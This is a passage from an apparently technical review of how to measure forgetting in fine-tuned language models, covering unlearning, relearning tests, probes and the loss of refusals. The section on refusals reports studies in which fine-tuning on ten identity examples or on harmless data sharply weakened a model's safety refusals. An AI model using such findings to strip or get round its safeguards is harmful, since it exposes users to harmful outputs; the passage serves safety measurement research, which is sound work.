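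Guessing inflates this ratio somewhat, but 88% is much too high for guessing to explain. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, so if the original model scores 75%, guessing alone gives a ratio of 33%. The 88% figure describes deliberate unlearning, and it doesn't show how much is recoverable after ordinary fine-tuning.

Another approach is to retrain on the lost material itself and count the steps needed to recover it. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many steps would distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports step counts so small that they are hard to interpret. After an edit to remove a secret, one step of direct training brought it back, but the unedited model needed two steps in the same test.

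*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains a model on paragraphs about the removed concept that leave out direct answers to the test questions, and treats any recovery as evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than lost. The paragraphs could still make some answers easier to guess, so a model that never knew the concept should receive the same training for comparison.

Failure to recover is weaker evidence that an ability is lost. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, 50 training steps on related text never raised the secret's probability above 0.0026, yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states (a probe) still detected the secret perfectly.

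Luo, Lee and colleagues compared relearning with learning from scratch. After 100 steps of English-only training, a bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained. From 1,000 steps onwards, it needed nearly as much French training as a model that had only seen English. This is good evidence that the model had lost most of its French by then.

But relearning time reflects suppression as well as erasure. In the artificial grammar, it began to increase while the internal states were still intact, because longer fine-tuning had pushed the deleted rules' probabilities lower. The model relearned the simplest rules more slowly than a new model learned them, since it first had to undo the suppression.

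The same idea could help interpret a rise in held-out NLL. A researcher could briefly train both the base and fine-tuned models on general text that does not overlap with the test set, then measure the gap between their test losses again. If the base model's loss went from 2.50 to 2.49 nats and the fine-tuned model's from 2.80 to 2.56, the gap would have shrunk from 0.30 to 0.07, so the training would have recovered about 77% of the rise without using the test text. Repeating this with less retraining would help show how much the model had relearned from the general text.

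### Loss of refusals

Average loss is least informative about safety, because a refusal can depend on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose the base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, and fine-tuning reduces this to 2%. Forward KL at the first token is 3.74 nats. If nothing else changes and replies average 100 tokens, the mean KL is 0.037 nats per token. Ordinary web text may contain no such requests, so the loss on it need not change.

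In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski checked by hand how many of 50 prompts Llama 2 7B chat refused. The original model refused 32, the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16, and the model trained on news articles refused 24. But training on news articles reduced performance on the ARC science questions much more than training on OpenOrca did. A single score for general forgetting could not have ranked the two fine-tuned models correctly on both refusals and science questions.

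Refusals can also come back quickly. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on ten examples that changed how it described its own identity, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals from the original model raised the score to about 99%. The refusals may only have been suppressed, but refusing is also simple to teach, so the model may have learned it again. Training a model that has had no safety training on the same ten refusals would help separate the two explanations.

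Harmless data can weaken refusals too. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 randomly chosen examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The share of harmful replies to one set of harmful requests rose from 12.75% to 36.75%.

One study found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly different internal states, while the internal signal associated with compliance became stronger. It concluded that the model still recognises harmful requests but has become more likely to answer them. That is plausible, but the two kinds of prompts also differ in wording and topic, so different internal states don't prove that the model still recognises harm.

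Measuring KL token by token on harmful prompts shows changes that an average over ordinary text would miss. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of the reply most. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with harmless training examples that weakened safety. They also found that examples that preserved safety caused little drift.

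Later tokens matter as well as the opening ones. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured KL on the fine-tuning data instead of on harmful prompts. The shift towards an unsafe model was largest near the start of each response, but some later tokens shifted too. Leaving the first five tokens of every response out of training improved safety somewhat but made the model less useful on other tasks.

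KL on harmful prompts can be large even when a model has become safer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, and reports high KL throughout their replies to safety prompts but low KL on general ones. The high KL reflects a change the training was meant to produce. Finding out whether a model has become safer or less safe requires checking its replies.
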